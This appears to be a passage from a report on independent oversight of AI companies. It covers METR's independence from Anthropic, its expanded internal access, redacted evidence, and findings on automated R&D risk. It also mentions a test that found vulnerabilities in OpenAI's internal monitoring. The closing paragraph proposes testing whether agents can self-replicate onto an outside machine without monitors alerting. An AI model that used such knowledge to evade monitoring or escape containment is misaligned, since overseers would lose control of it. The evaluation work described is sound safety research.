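Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the *Frontier Risk Report*, doubts that audits can yet deliver what people expect of them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that the science of loss of control is still too young to have settled measurements. Anthropic's numbered claims are better structured, but METR still had to give a best guess instead of a pass or fail.

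### METR's independence and later work

Some critics think METR is too close to the companies for its reviews to count as outside checks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its social ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

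The objection about authority is hard to answer, because METR cannot compel a company to show it anything or to act on its findings. METR's ties to the industry are a reason for caution, but its published verdicts do not look like those of a reviewer under the industry's control. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and the October review made a similar criticism of a different argument. Reviewers with no links to the industry could test whether METR is too lenient by assessing the same internal documents separately.

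Anthropic has since given METR much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October the company announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also provided hardware and office space, and gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. The October review did not benefit from these terms because METR had earlier agreed to do it.

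Reviewers given more access have not always been able to publish more of what they saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check METR's interpretation of it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

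The extra access produced a more specific finding than the October review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A checker could seek the same kind of finding for replication if Anthropic had a threshold for it.

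METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. METR's *Updates* page lists no second report up to 5 November, but it also omits the first, so this is only weak evidence that the second is unfinished. The page does list a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit research group, found new vulnerabilities. A second four-company report would therefore have direct evidence about monitoring at two companies instead of one.

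METR could make the next exercise more useful for judging self-replication by testing whether agents with an employee's permissions can set up a working model on a machine outside the company's control. It could simulate that machine on an isolated network and use an open-weight model, so that neither the agents nor the company's weights would have to leave containment. METR could then record how many attempts succeeded, how long each took, and whether the company's monitors raised an alert before the model was running.
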